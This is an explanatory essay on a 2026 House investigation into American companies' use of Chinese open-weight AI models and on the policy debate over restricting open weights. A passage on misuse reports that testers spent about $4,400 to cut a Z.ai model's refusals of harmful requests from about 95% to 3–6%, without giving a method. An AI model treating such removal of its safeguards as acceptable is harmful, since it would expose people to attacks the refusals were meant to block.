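On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House of Representatives committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into why American firms use Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) found that the models spread because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. The investigators obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

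Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, each of which had cost at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. That could be as little as

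25 × $5,000 = $125,000

in total, so the number of families doesn't show how much DoorDash relies on them.

Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese model developer. Their statements are unusually direct evidence of how publishing weights affects developers and users. Airbnb got an Alibaba model it could adapt and run on servers of its choice, and Alibaba got no payment from a large American company. Alibaba might still benefit from the publicity or from improvements that outsiders share.

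Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) adds that the investigation found Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on the leading site for open models over the previous year. The investigation also found that the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent ranking, behind six Chinese ones.

#### How hard it would be to switch

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think models could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from.

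DoorDash's evidence is mixed on how hard it is to switch models. It estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. It also has its own copies of the models, so it wouldn't need to hurry. The Huawei comparison is more useful as a warning about hidden risks than as an estimate of switching costs. Cursor used Kimi without disclosing it, which shows that buyers may not know which model a product uses.

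The chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure, and requiring sellers to list the models in their products. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they also want an American open-weight initiative. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), one question in the inquiry was whether US policy leaves firms to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap Chinese ones.

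### Losing markets or keeping a lead

In 2026, Americans debated whether the government should limit the use of Chinese open-weight models and whether it should discourage American developers from publishing their own. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the first possibility in July when he said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist.

#### The case that restriction gives markets away

*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that without safer American open-weight models, the United States will lose developers worldwide to China. A developer in Nairobi who can't afford Claude, for instance, will use whatever capable model is free to download. *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), published by the research organisation CSIS, warns that America's strategy of building the most advanced models could be losing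 ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

The loss might grow over time. The USCC (2026), a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a feedback loop in which low prices bring more users, whose work leads to better models, which attract more users. But Jamison and Yu found only statistically weak support for the step from more users to better models.

Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that overly broad restrictions push foreign developers towards Chinese chips as well as Chinese models. If programmers optimise their software for Huawei's chips, American chip makers could lose sales even where American models remain better.

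#### The case that restriction preserves a lead

Supporters of restriction reply that a published American model would help China too. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Mahmood estimated that Chinese AI was about seven months behind American AI and argued that Chinese companies increasingly owe their success to extracting American technology. If these companies already work hard to collect Claude's answers, giving them the weights would spare them that work and teach them more.

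Military use strengthens the argument for restricting weights, because the publisher of an American open-weight model could not cut off military users. The House investigators found a Chinese military tender for a cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and a separate project that would run four Chinese developers' models on a network disconnected from the internet.

Published models are also easier to misuse. The chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had five months earlier judged too dangerous for general release. According to Bot Mutiny, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the Z.ai model's refusals from about 95% of harmful requests to between 3% and 6%. But attackers can already download this Chinese model, which weakens the case for restricting American models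 of similar ability.

#### Which models each side has in mind

The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different models. A country loses everyday customers abroad if it has no good, cheap model for them to download, and it loses a technical lead if it publishes a model its rivals can't yet match. Meta's approach avoids much of both losses. Meta published a model no better than the leading Chinese ones, so it revealed little new capability, and it kept Muse Wonder closed.

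Under this approach, a foreign bank that needs its own copy still can't get the best American model, and may choose Kimi K3 over the weaker Muse Spark Open. Companies that publish slightly weaker models will therefore compete well only if those models stay close to the best Chinese open-weight model, or if customers will accept a somewhat worse model because it is American.

China might also impose restrictions. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that President Xi Jinping has called for both openness and control. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers could publish basic models freely, would need a security review to publish advanced ones, and would have to keep the most sensitive ones in China. American firms could keep using the Chinese models they have already downloaded, but they might not get the next ones. An American or European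 developer with a good open-weight model could then win those customers.
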